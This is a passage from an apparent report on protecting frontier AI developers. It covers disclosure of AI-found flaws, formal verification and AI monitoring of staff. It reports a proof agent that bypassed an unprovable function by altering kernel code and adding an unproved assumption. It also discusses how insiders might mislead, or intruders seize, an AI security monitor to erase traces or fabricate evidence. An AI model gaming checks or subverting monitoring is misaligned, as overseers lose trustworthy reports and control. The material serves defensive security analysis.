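Maintainers had thus fixed about 12 per cent of the reported flaws. False reports probably explain only a small part of why the rest remained unfixed. If the 3,225 unreviewed reports were wrong as often as the reviewed findings, about 190 of them would be false. The confirmed findings also include real flaws that maintainers already knew about or may decide not to fix. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that some totals had fallen since October because many reports had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

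By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, a rate of about 6 per cent, according to Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Since then, the company has reported roughly 3,500 more flaws and maintainers have fixed about 530 more. At that pace, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even with no new reports.

A maintainer who receives a report has to understand it, decide whether it matters, and write a fix that does not break the many programs that rely on the software. Anthropic suggests a fix when it can, but the maintainer still has to check it carefully, since code from a stranger could introduce a new flaw, accidentally or deliberately. Users then have to install the update.

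Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has paid staff and has done much better than volunteer projects. While Anthropic was validating and submitting its first Firefox flaw, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, including unvalidated ones, and fixed most of the 112 resulting reports in a single release. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Firefox went from about 20 security fixes a month in 2025 to about 400 in April 2026. A frontier developer has more engineers and money than most open-source projects, so its experience with its own code should be closer to Mozilla's than to a volunteer project's.

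### Shorter deadlines

Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software usually reports it privately and publishes the details later. The time in between, called the disclosure period, gives the maker a chance to repair the software, and the coming publication discourages delay. For years the usual limit was 90 days.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, will shorten its disclosure period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It will publish flaws whether or not a fix exists. Starting on 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, with a target of seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

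Both organisations expect AI to make it more likely that somebody else finds the same flaw while it is still secret. If that chance were 1 per cent a day, it would be about 60 per cent over 90 days (1 − 0.99⁹⁰) and about 26 per cent over 30 days. But a shorter disclosure deadline reduces the danger only if makers repair flaws faster, because every attacker can read about the flaw once the deadline passes.

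Project Zero is cutting its period in stages because the software makers it consulted raised this problem. They also feared that engineers would rush to fix flaws with deadlines and neglect worse ones, and that makers who could not meet a deadline would stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Deadlines can also slip. In mid-2026, VulnCheck's *Anthropic ledger* criticised Anthropic for not publishing ten findings that had passed its 90-day limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic has since given maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that were already overdue.

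Publishing a fix creates another risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Silvanovich thinks defenders should assume that attackers can do this at once, and Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install updates. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a fix before it publishes full technical details. If Silvanovich is right, that wait gives little protection, and a frontier developer should be able to install a fix from an outside supplier within hours. When it can't, it needs a way to switch off the affected feature until the fix is installed.

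### Replacing other companies' software

Updates do not fix flaws that the maker has not found, and business software often comes without its source code. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral showed the risk to a frontier developer while taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through third-party business software in under 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages, but not source code or weights.

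According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post report, the messages came from a system where staff discuss frontier models. Algorithmic insights could leak that way even if the weights were safe. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days attacking its own software directly, without success. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and a few days of failed attempts don't prove the software is secure, but the account is consistent with the bought software being the weaker part.

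Mathur reports that Anthropic now plans to replace third-party software with its own, which Claude helps it write faster. A replacement can omit features the company does not need, which leaves less code to attack. The company can also scan and repair the replacement without waiting for a supplier. Attackers cannot get a copy to study, and a spy who compromises the old supplier no longer gains a way into Anthropic through that software.

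Replacing a program with new code brings new flaws. Users and security researchers have tested popular programs for years, while the company would have to find the mistakes in its replacement on its own. A program's age is now a weaker guarantee of safety, given the flaws that AI has found in Linux and OpenSSL, but there is little direct evidence on whether AI-written replacements are safer. The company should also avoid relying on the same model to write and check the code, since it may miss its own mistakes. Testing in an isolated copy helps because a crash is evidence of a flaw whichever model wrote the program.

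*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other systems. Makers had fixed the five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of the others were still unfixed. These findings are an indirect warning that companies can adopt new software faster than they secure it. They are weaker evidence about a small internal program that a company has tested thoroughly.

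Replacement makes most sense for simple tools that sit close to valuable data. Rewriting an operating system or an encryption library would be much riskier, because mistakes are easy to make and have severe consequences.

### Whether defenders gain the advantage

Brockman thinks AI may change the economics of security in defenders' favour. OpenAI has released its strongest cyber models only to trusted defenders, who can use them before attackers have anything comparable. Defenders can also give the models their own source code, while an outsider often has to probe a running system. But Brockman warns that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind. Developers therefore benefit from the head start only if they use those months to fix the flaws they find.

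Attackers can get in through a single unrepaired flaw, and they can spend weeks on one target. But the more often different models find the same flaws, the more a defender gains by scanning first, because the attacker's model will mostly find flaws the defender has already repaired. The remaining danger comes from flaws that only the attacker's model finds and flaws that both models find but nobody has fixed.

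The balance therefore depends on who can read the code and who can repair it.

| Software | Who can read the code | Who can repair it | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | The developer, unless the code leaks | The developer, at once | Defender, if it scans every change |
| Open source | Everyone | Maintainers for all users; the developer for its own copy | Attacker, until the developer has installed a fix |
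| Bought from a supplier | Usually only the supplier | Usually only the supplier | Attacker, if the supplier is slow |

A developer can improve its position in the second row by repairing its own copy of an open-source program without waiting for the maintainer. It then has to merge its changes into every later version, which is practical for a few critical programs but not for thousands. Sharing the repair with the maintainer avoids this work but adds to the maintainer's queue.

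The list of known but unrepaired flaws needs protection too, because an intruder who read it would know exactly where to attack. For flaws in open-source software, Anthropic initially publishes only a hash, a short code calculated from the flaw's details. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic has not altered its report. Only the people and agents who repair the flaws should have access to a developer's internal list, and each should see only the part they are working on.

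OpenAI has started training models specifically to write more secure code, and wants to eliminate some kinds of flaw from new software. Brockman expects models to help prove mathematically that programs are secure, which could catch flaws that a scan would miss.

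## Software with machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of the kinds defined in advance, whereas a scan can find flaws but cannot show that none are left. An engineer first writes a specification of what the program must do, in a notation as strict as a programming language. A person or an AI model then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones, so it does not matter who wrote the proof.

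### A rule for a gateway

Suppose that every file leaving a developer's protected network passes through one gateway program, and that the company labels its files with tags such as "weights" or "public". The rule is that no file tagged as weights leaves unless the gateway has recorded two approvals. In logical notation:

∀ f: sent(f) ∧ tag(f) = weights → ∃ p, q: p ≠ q ∧ approved(p, f) ∧ approved(q, f)

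In words, for every file f with the tag "weights" that the gateway has sent, two different people, p and q, approved f. The condition p ≠ q is easy to forget. Without it, p and q could be the same person, so a gateway that accepted a single approval would pass the check.

The proof covers the gateway's starting state and every operation it can perform. When the program starts, it has sent nothing, so the rule holds. Recording another approval cannot break the rule. Sending a file could, so the proof must show that the code never reaches the send instruction without finding two approvals from different people. If the rule holds at the start and no operation can break it, it holds after any sequence of operations, including sequences nobody thought to test.

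If an intruder can swap a file after the gateway checks its approvals but before the gateway opens it, the gateway might send a different file from the one people approved. A test would rarely catch this because the swap has to happen in that interval, but the proof would fail. A gateway that blocks everything would obey the rule that only approved files may leave, so the developer needs another rule to ensure that properly approved files get through.

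The proof covers only the program. If an engineer tags a weight file as "public", the gateway can send it without approvals and the rule still holds. A thief who has taken over two approvers' accounts can supply both approvals. The proof also assumes the computer carries out its instructions correctly. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory so often that neighbouring bits flip. If the gateway stores the number of approvals, one flipped bit can change the count from 1 to 3.

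### seL4 and the Little Bird helicopter

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. It keeps other programs apart and controls which of them may communicate. According to Heiser (2026), *seL4*, the initial proof that the kernel's code meets its specification took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. That is about two working hours per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and new research. At 11 person-years per 8,500 lines, an operating system of 10 million lines would take about 13,000 person-years. Heiser says effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so the real figure would be much higher.

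The team has kept adding to the proof. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a 480,000-line version that also shows the compiled program matches the source code, so a faulty compiler could not undo the result. Heiser now puts the proof at well over a million lines. According to the seL4 website, the company Proofcraft has since proved that seL4 keeps programs' data confidential on 64-bit Arm processors.

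DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested verified software against attackers. Researchers worked on a hobby quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team that had the source code and took part in design meetings attacked both aircraft at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). At the start, it easily took control of both. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), the team compromised the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in third-party components.

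The researchers and Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the critical software. On the computer that communicates with the ground, seL4 kept the critical code in a separate partition from the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux. The researchers also proved properties of the whole design, such as protection against commands from unauthorised senders.

DARPA's *HACMS* case study reports that the red team had six weeks to break into the helicopter and failed. The organisers then let the team start inside the camera partition, as if a break-in had already succeeded. Fisher writes that the team could run its own code there with full administrator rights. The team still could not get out of the partition or disrupt the other systems, even when DARPA repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board.

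This is unusually good evidence, because the same team had beaten the earlier software and knew the new version in detail. But it does not show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, since the engineers had also partitioned the software and rewritten parts of it in a safer programming language. The helicopter's flight computer still ran a commercial operating system without a proof, and the computer running seL4 shielded it from outside contact. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, and saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who took over such a user's identity. The gateway's approvals have the same weakness.

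### How AI has cut the labour

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports a much cheaper proof about a complete kernel. The two MIT researchers used Claude to verify xv6, a teaching operating system of 6,657 lines that includes a file system and runs on several processor cores. AI agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of specifications and proofs, and other tools generated another 331,000 lines. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented servers. They found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that comes with it.

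Even if both researchers worked full time throughout, that is about seven person-months, or a twentieth of the labour for seL4's first proof. Unlike seL4's proofs, the xv6 proof does not show that one program cannot read another's data, but seL4's proofs cover only a single processor core. Proof length would be a worse basis for comparison than labour. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) criticised a published table that made newer systems look more efficient than seL4 because they needed fewer lines of proof per line of code. The xv6 proof needed about 240 lines per line of code, against 24 for seL4, although it took far less labour.

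Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to do much of the design. Their agents described the file system in terms of raw disk blocks and could not finish the proofs until the researchers made them reason about files and directories. When given vague goals, agents spent days adding material without getting closer to a proof. One agent missed a bug that made a function impossible to prove correct, and got around the problem by changing the kernel's code and adding an unproved assumption. The researchers' final check lists every assumption the proof relies on, which should expose such shortcuts.

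AI has also made verified software easier to change. Any edit to xv6 moves instructions in the compiled program, which breaks proofs that refer to their positions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours.

Other projects in 2026 show the same trend:

- In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers had Claude Code prove that one stage of a compiler works correctly. They gave guidance and reviewed the result, but wrote no proofs directly.
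- The researchers behind *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole theorems about software to ordinary coding agents, which did better than systems built for proving theorems.
- Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code from real products into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and had AI systems prove it correct.
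- A talk from the Lean (2026) project quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

These are mostly reports by people who chose their own projects, so a common test gives a fairer picture. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 tasks built from real software projects. In the main version, an agent gets a set of specifications and must write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, finished 27 tasks within the 90-minute limit, compared with eight for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 met 87.3 per cent of the specifications, but those it missed were mostly the hardest, and a gateway with one unproved rule may still have a security hole.

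Ye and colleagues found that completed projects relied on libraries of shared intermediate results, which the agents often failed to build for harder tasks. Agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct. The slower speed is acceptable in exchange for an easier proof when a gateway handles only a few files a day. The benchmark probably understates what a developer could achieve, because its agents had 90 minutes while Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave theirs months, and newer models have come out since.

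### What to verify first

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification ninth in importance, one place below the secure weight module. The paper suggests starting with properties such as a guaranteed limit on how much data a machine can upload, and complete audit logs that nobody can alter. Programs that enforce these properties are good candidates because they are small, their purpose rarely changes, and a failure would be serious.

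| Component | What to prove | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Key service | It releases the key to the weights only to approved programs | Good; AI systems have already proved similar cryptographic code |
| Access gateway | No file tagged as weights leaves without two approvals | Good, if one program controls the exit |
| Egress meter | Outgoing data never exceeds the daily cap | Good |
| Isolation layer | Programs in separate partitions cannot read or change each other's data | Proofs exist for seL4, but not for a large AI server |
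| Software that answers customers | One customer's data never reaches another | Partial; the software is large and changes often |
| Training code | No short description of correct behaviour | Poor |

The median update to xv6 took 35 minutes, so frequent changes alone no longer rule out verification. The longest update also changed the specification. The specification for training code would change constantly, because researchers keep changing what the code should do. They also cannot specify in advance what a good model is, and their code depends on large libraries and on drivers for AI chips. A developer could prove narrow facts about such code, for example that it writes snapshots of the model only to approved storage, but not that it trains the model well.

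HACMS suggests that a system can be protected without verifying all of its code. Engineers rebuild the critical parts and confine the rest, as the HACMS engineers confined the helicopter's camera software. Fisher compares this to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes. A frontier developer could likewise leave its training code unverified and verify the gateway that anything leaving the training cluster must pass through.

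Verifying the isolation inside the cluster would be harder. Training servers have many processor cores, and seL4's proofs do not yet cover multicore systems. Heiser also concedes that seL4 is hard to use because it comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and that most successful products built on it have needed help from its creators or their former students. Ready-made systems built on seL4 are starting to make it easier to use, but they are mainly for vehicles and other embedded devices.

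### Errors in the specification and the hardware model

Critics object that a proof only moves the weak point, because an attacker can instead look for something the specification omits or for a difference between the real hardware and the proof's mathematical model of it. Both problems occur in practice. Ye and colleagues wrote their specifications carefully and reviewed them by hand, but still found errors later. Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered near the end of their project that their theorem about recovering from a power failure was worthless because it assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh disk. An agent had noted this assumption in a long design document that they had not read in full.

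The hardware model had errors too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official description of the RISC-V processor design that they used. They also ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 differences from their model. In the most serious one, the model's disk always completed requests in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. Until they corrected this, their proof was valid only for disks that complete requests in order, and the real system's disk might not.

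Heiser agrees that nobody can prove a specification matches everything people expect of it, because expectations are informal. But a team can prove that the specification has particular properties, as the seL4 team did for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the gateway, a developer could try to prove that no single person can cause a weight file to leave. The proof would fail if the specification lacked the condition p ≠ q, revealing the mistake.

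Kaashoek and Zeldovich argue that people need to check only the final theorem and the definitions it uses, because the proof checker handles the rest. For their main theorem, that is about 4,600 lines of their own definitions plus 21,000 lines describing the processor, far less than 1.6 million lines. They also ran the system to confirm that it produces output, since a kernel that did nothing would satisfy their theorem. Ye and colleagues added a check to their benchmark that accepts a formal proof that no program could meet a given specification, or that the specifications contradict each other. This check cannot detect a specification that is consistent but forbids the wrong thing.

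The reply about hardware is weaker. Unverified software depends on the hardware too, so a proof does not add to the risk, and everyone who uses the same processor model benefits when somebody corrects it. But Heiser writes that if someone can physically make the hardware misbehave, "all bets are off". seL4's proofs also do not yet rule out timing leaks, in which a program sends information by varying how long something takes. This matters more for the isolation layer than for a gateway on its own machine in a locked room.

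Combining verified parts also does not guarantee a secure system. In the programme of the seL4 (2026) summit, keynote speaker Anjana Rajan writes that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". For example, even a perfect gateway cannot stop data leaving through a backup server that has its own internet connection. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, argues in the same programme that the aim is to make attacks too expensive, not impossible. By that measure, proofs are attractive now that they cost less, because a verified gateway withstands any number of AI agents looking for a bug that violates its rule. The remaining attacks, such as bribing an approver, taking over staff accounts or persuading an engineer to change a tag, are more laborious.

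## AI monitoring and narrow permissions for staff

Bribed approvers and stolen staff accounts get past even a verified gateway, because the company gave them access for legitimate reasons. The company can give each person less access and check more closely how they use it, but both have traditionally taken too much staff time. Cheap, capable AI could make both practical, as Buck Shlegeris argued in the Redwood Research blog post *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024).

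Shlegeris wrote about using AI to enforce security rules, not to repair software. These are rules that security teams want but cannot staff, or that create a new risk because an employee who reviews everybody's work can see a lot worth stealing. He focused on insiders because most outside attackers first have to impersonate one. He assumed that the AI doing the checking was not working against the company.

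### Four policies that AI makes affordable

Suppose an engineer logs in to a storage server, lists a folder, restarts a service and then copies a snapshot of the company's best model to a personal folder. Under Shlegeris's first strategy, monitoring, an AI model checks each command in context before it runs. This monitor would let the engineer list the folder and restart the service, but it would block the copy and alert a colleague, who would ask the engineer about it. If a command looked only slightly odd, the monitor would let it run and mark it for later review without telling the engineer. Companies already require a second person's approval for a few sensitive operations, but an AI monitor could check every command.

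People could not review every action taken by a company's staff and their programs, as a rough calculation shows. If there are ten million actions a day and each review takes ten seconds, the reviews would take about 28,000 hours a day, or 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts. A model that reads 1,000 tokens per action would process ten billion tokens a day. At RAND's 2024 estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, that would cost less than $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. A company could reduce this large cost by using simple rules to approve the most routine actions.

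Monitoring fails if the model overlooks the harm in a command. Shlegeris's second strategy, trust displacement, avoids this by having an AI do the sensitive task, so that staff no longer need the access it requires. An engineer who now has full control of a server would instead write, "The disk on server 12 is full, please free some space," and an administrator AI would find and delete the old log files. The engineer could no longer copy anything from that server, and hiding a theft in a plain request is probably harder because the AI chooses the commands. The administrator AI needs tight limits of its own, like any other AI agent.

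The third strategy is to write much narrower permissions. A nightly script that summarises training runs needs to read one folder of logs and write one report. It does not need the network or the weights, but it often runs with all the permissions of the engineer who wrote it. SELinux, a set of security tools for the Linux operating system, can restrict the script to exactly what it needs. Somebody has to write perhaps 100 lines of rules, run the script, find out which permission is missing and try again. Shlegeris wrote that hardly anyone outside the military bothers, and that companies tend to use a simpler tool with weaker protection. An AI could do this tedious work quickly. It could also give a researcher access to one project's files and remove that access when the project ends.

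Finally, an AI could investigate every alert. Security software already flags events such as a 3 a.m. login from a new country, but somebody has to find out why each one happened. An AI could check whether the employee was travelling, whether they used their usual laptop and what the account did next, then close the case or pass it to a person.

Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether these measures would radically reduce security risk overall. He thought they could drastically reduce the risk of insiders taking out substantial amounts of data. They would do much less to stop a researcher from telling a friend an idea from memory.

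### One real case among 36,500 alerts

Thieves are rare, so nearly all alerts about staff are false, even when the monitor is very accurate. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the monitor raises one false alarm per 100,000 actions, and that an AI investigator then clears 99 per cent of the alerts.

| | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by staff and their programs | 10,000,000 | 3.65 billion |
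| Alerts from the monitor | 100 | 36,500 |
| Alerts left for people | 1 | 365 |
| Real cases | – | 1 |

If each alert took a person half an hour, 36,500 alerts would keep about ten people busy all year, and they would find one thief at most. With the AI investigator, the remaining 365 alerts would take about 180 hours. The result depends heavily on the monitor's false alarm rate. At one false alarm per 10,000 actions, people would get ten alerts a day instead of one.

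According to *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI systems for sorting alerts, company security teams often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and in some studies nearly 99 per cent of these were false alarms.

Each filter can also miss a real theft. If the monitor had a 90 per cent chance of flagging the thief, and the investigator a 90 per cent chance of passing the alert on, an alert about the theft would reach a person 81 per cent of the time. A theft that goes on for months gives the monitor more chances, but they are not independent, because a model that misreads one upload as harmless will probably misread the next one too. Clearing 99 per cent of alerts is therefore useful only if the investigator rarely clears a real one.

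### How often AI closes a real case

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested this on 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording of activity on a company-style network. Of these, 225 were related to an attack under way during the recording. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, tools for searching the logs and tried five common ways of organising its work. All five missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. In the illustrative example, a company with such an investigator would have at least a 40 per cent chance of wrongly closing its one real case.

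The model often took an empty search result as evidence that the activity was harmless. One of the five approaches dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches had found nothing, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one had found something. Asking the model to check its own reasoning made its decisions less accurate. In one approach, this review corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones.

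Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another looks for contradictions and gaps without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A judge weighs both sides and can order more searches. The judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was thorough enough. This system missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to people, but 18 per cent of all alerts were real attacks, so it cleared all but about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, close to the 99 per cent clearance rate in the example.

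The 3.1 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for thefts by staff. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule fired on harmless activity in this sample. A simple filter that flagged every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8 per cent of the attack alerts without a false alarm. Most of the attack was also scanning websites for weaknesses, which looks very different from an employee misusing legitimate access. The comparison between the approaches is more informative because they all used the same model and logs.

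Newer models do better on other small tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all the real attacks and 46 of the 50 false alerts in one collection. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised four of the five real attacks and all 30 false alerts. Five attacks are far too few to estimate how often a model misses one.

People do not reliably correct the AI's mistakes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts sort suspicious emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Analysts with an AI agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mainly because they only had to look at emails the agent flagged. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial also included planted false verdicts, and when one wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw the verdict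 missed the email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts without the agent.

Bono concluded that there is little point in people reviewing emails the agent has cleared. That makes sense for phishing, where a company receives many malicious emails and can survive missing one. A frontier developer might lose its weights through a single miss, so it has reason to have some cleared alerts rechecked by reviewers who do not see the AI's verdict. Rechecking five of the 99 alerts cleared each day would catch a particular mistake only about 5 per cent of the time, so staged thefts are a better test. If a red team staged 100 thefts and the AI cleared none of them, the company could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 3 per cent of similar cases.

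### What companies use today

Brockman wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI uses AI to investigate "almost all of our initial security alerts" before people get involved. The company is increasingly connecting alerts to limited automatic responses, while people remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact. Brockman advises other organisations to start by having an agent review resolved alerts with read-only access to the logs, while people make every decision. Later the agent can handle live alerts, and eventually it can close narrowly defined kinds of false alarm by itself. Brockman published no error rates, and his account does not separate alerts about staff from alerts about outsiders.

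The Anthropic team that builds intrusion detection systems uses Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to create software that sorts alerts automatically and speeds up investigations. Google sells an agent for this purpose. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that, by Google's count, the agent handled more than five million alerts in a year, or about 14,000 a day.

The best evidence on permissions is a Microsoft trial reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025). In it, 162 administrators worked on four tasks involving rules about who may sign in and under what conditions, and about half of them could use an AI agent's suggestions. That group's total score was 48 per cent higher than the others', and it needed 43 per cent less time to reach the same accuracy.

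The hardest task, and the one that matters most to a defender, was working out which recommended protections were missing. Administrators scored 0.15 out of 1 without the agent and 0.46 with it, which is a large improvement but still a poor result. The simulated organisation was also much smaller than a frontier developer. Bono and colleagues recruited freelancers, who may know less about a company's systems than its own administrators. The trial did not cover detailed rules for individual programs, such as those in SELinux.

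The other two strategies seem less advanced. When Shlegeris wrote his post, AI companies were not planning to implement such measures. Since then, programmers have begun building tools that use a language model to block harmful commands before they run. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it screens every command its staff type, or that it has handed its administrators' access to an AI.

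### The Google engineer who took a thousand files

The best-documented insider theft from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Copying the files' contents into a note-taking program on a company laptop and uploading the notes as PDFs helped Ding avoid immediate detection. During that year, Ding was in contact with a Chinese start-up that wanted a chief technology officer, and later founded another company in China.

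Google logged file transfers, ran software to detect data leaving its network and compared the places where staff logged in with the places where they used their badges. It noticed nothing until Ding uploaded more files from China in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that the files were evidence of work done at Google, and on 8 December signed a statement that all copies had been deleted. Google searched Ding's past network activity only after Ding had resigned and the company had learned that Ding had spoken at an investor conference as the head of a start-up. It discovered the earlier uploads on 29 December. Security camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge in California while Ding was in China.

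The first upload had taken place more than 19 months earlier, although the trial judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. During the three weeks in December, Ding also downloaded the stolen secrets to a personal computer. He did so less than two weeks before resigning, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, and therefore after signing the statement.

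| Strategy | What it might have done | What would have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing every action | Flagged a year of PDF uploads to a personal account | The laptop would have to record the steps before each upload |
| Having an AI do the sensitive task | Little | Ding took documents, and engineers need to read documents |
| Writing fine permissions | Reduced the number of files Ding could open | Ding's job gave a reason to see some of them |
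| Investigating every alert | Found the earlier uploads by 8 December 2023 | The investigator would need access to old logs |

Investigating the alert thoroughly would have helped most, because the evidence was already in Google's logs. An AI investigator could have searched them the same day, whereas a person with many cases to close may accept a plausible explanation and a signature.

Finer permissions might have helped too. Ding worked on software for AI chips that Google bought from another company, but the stolen files included internal specifications of Google's own chips. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued many of the documents were open to a wide range of employees and contractors.

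A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months in prison for the trade secret counts. Ding is appealing. Such a short sentence may not deter other insiders much, which makes early detection more important.

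Other cases rest on allegations. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take the secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). Apple is suing over former employees who now work at OpenAI. According to The Information, Apple alleges that some of them opened its confidential documents after leaving. If that is true, a system that withdraws all of a person's permissions when they leave would have prevented it.

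### Gaps in the records and resistance from staff

An AI can only investigate what the company records. A commenter on *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* pointed out that many organisations do not log their computers' internet address lookups because there are too many. Software that monitors a laptop cannot record every opened file without slowing the machine down or filling the database. Staff can also perform the same action through several programs, so a monitor that covers only one will miss the others. A developer therefore has to improve its logging before it can benefit much from an AI that reads the logs. It could start with the few systems that hold weights or sensitive research.

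The same reader doubted that AI could make narrow permissions easy. Giving people only the access their current way of working requires is a start, but the larger gains come from finding ways to do the job with less. Employees dislike changing how they work, especially if it adds steps, and those at AI companies can threaten to join a competitor. Trust displacement may avoid some of this resistance, because staff have a reason to give up access if asking an administrator AI is faster than typing the commands themselves. Even if an AI writes narrow permissions well, they probably won't last if they block people several times a day.

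### The monitor as a target

An insider may be able to mislead the monitoring model into treating a theft as harmless. Shlegeris replied that a spy has little chance to practise against the company's own system, since the first failed attempt may get them fired, but he conceded that spies could experiment with public models at home. The company can also keep text written by the suspect away from the investigating model. For instance, to look into unusual network traffic, the model may need only the times, sizes and destinations of the transfers.

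An attacker could also try to take over the monitor itself. Like a system administrator's account, which intelligence agencies prize, it would give an intruder access to many systems. An intruder who controlled an AI with access to all logs and the power to block staff could erase the traces of a theft, or invent evidence against an employee who had noticed something. The more a company relies on the monitor, the more damage a takeover would do.

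The danger depends mostly on what the monitor is allowed to do. A model that can read logs and raise alerts, but cannot delete records, change permissions or send data outside, is much less useful to a thief. The company can store the logs where nobody, including the monitor, can alter them. It can require two people to approve any change to the monitor's instructions, as it might for changes to training code, and use a second model from a different developer to check the first. Brockman's limits on automatic responses serve the same purpose. An administrator AI that takes over access from staff cannot be restricted as tightly, because it needs powerful permissions to do its job. Trust displacement therefore carries more of this risk than monitoring does.

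### Privacy and the freedom to raise concerns

AI that is able to investigate every security alert could also be used to monitor all employees. OpenAI's security team uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of press leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which cites The Information. The team gives it a news article, and it searches internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages for the same information. It then suggests possible sources by showing who had access. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

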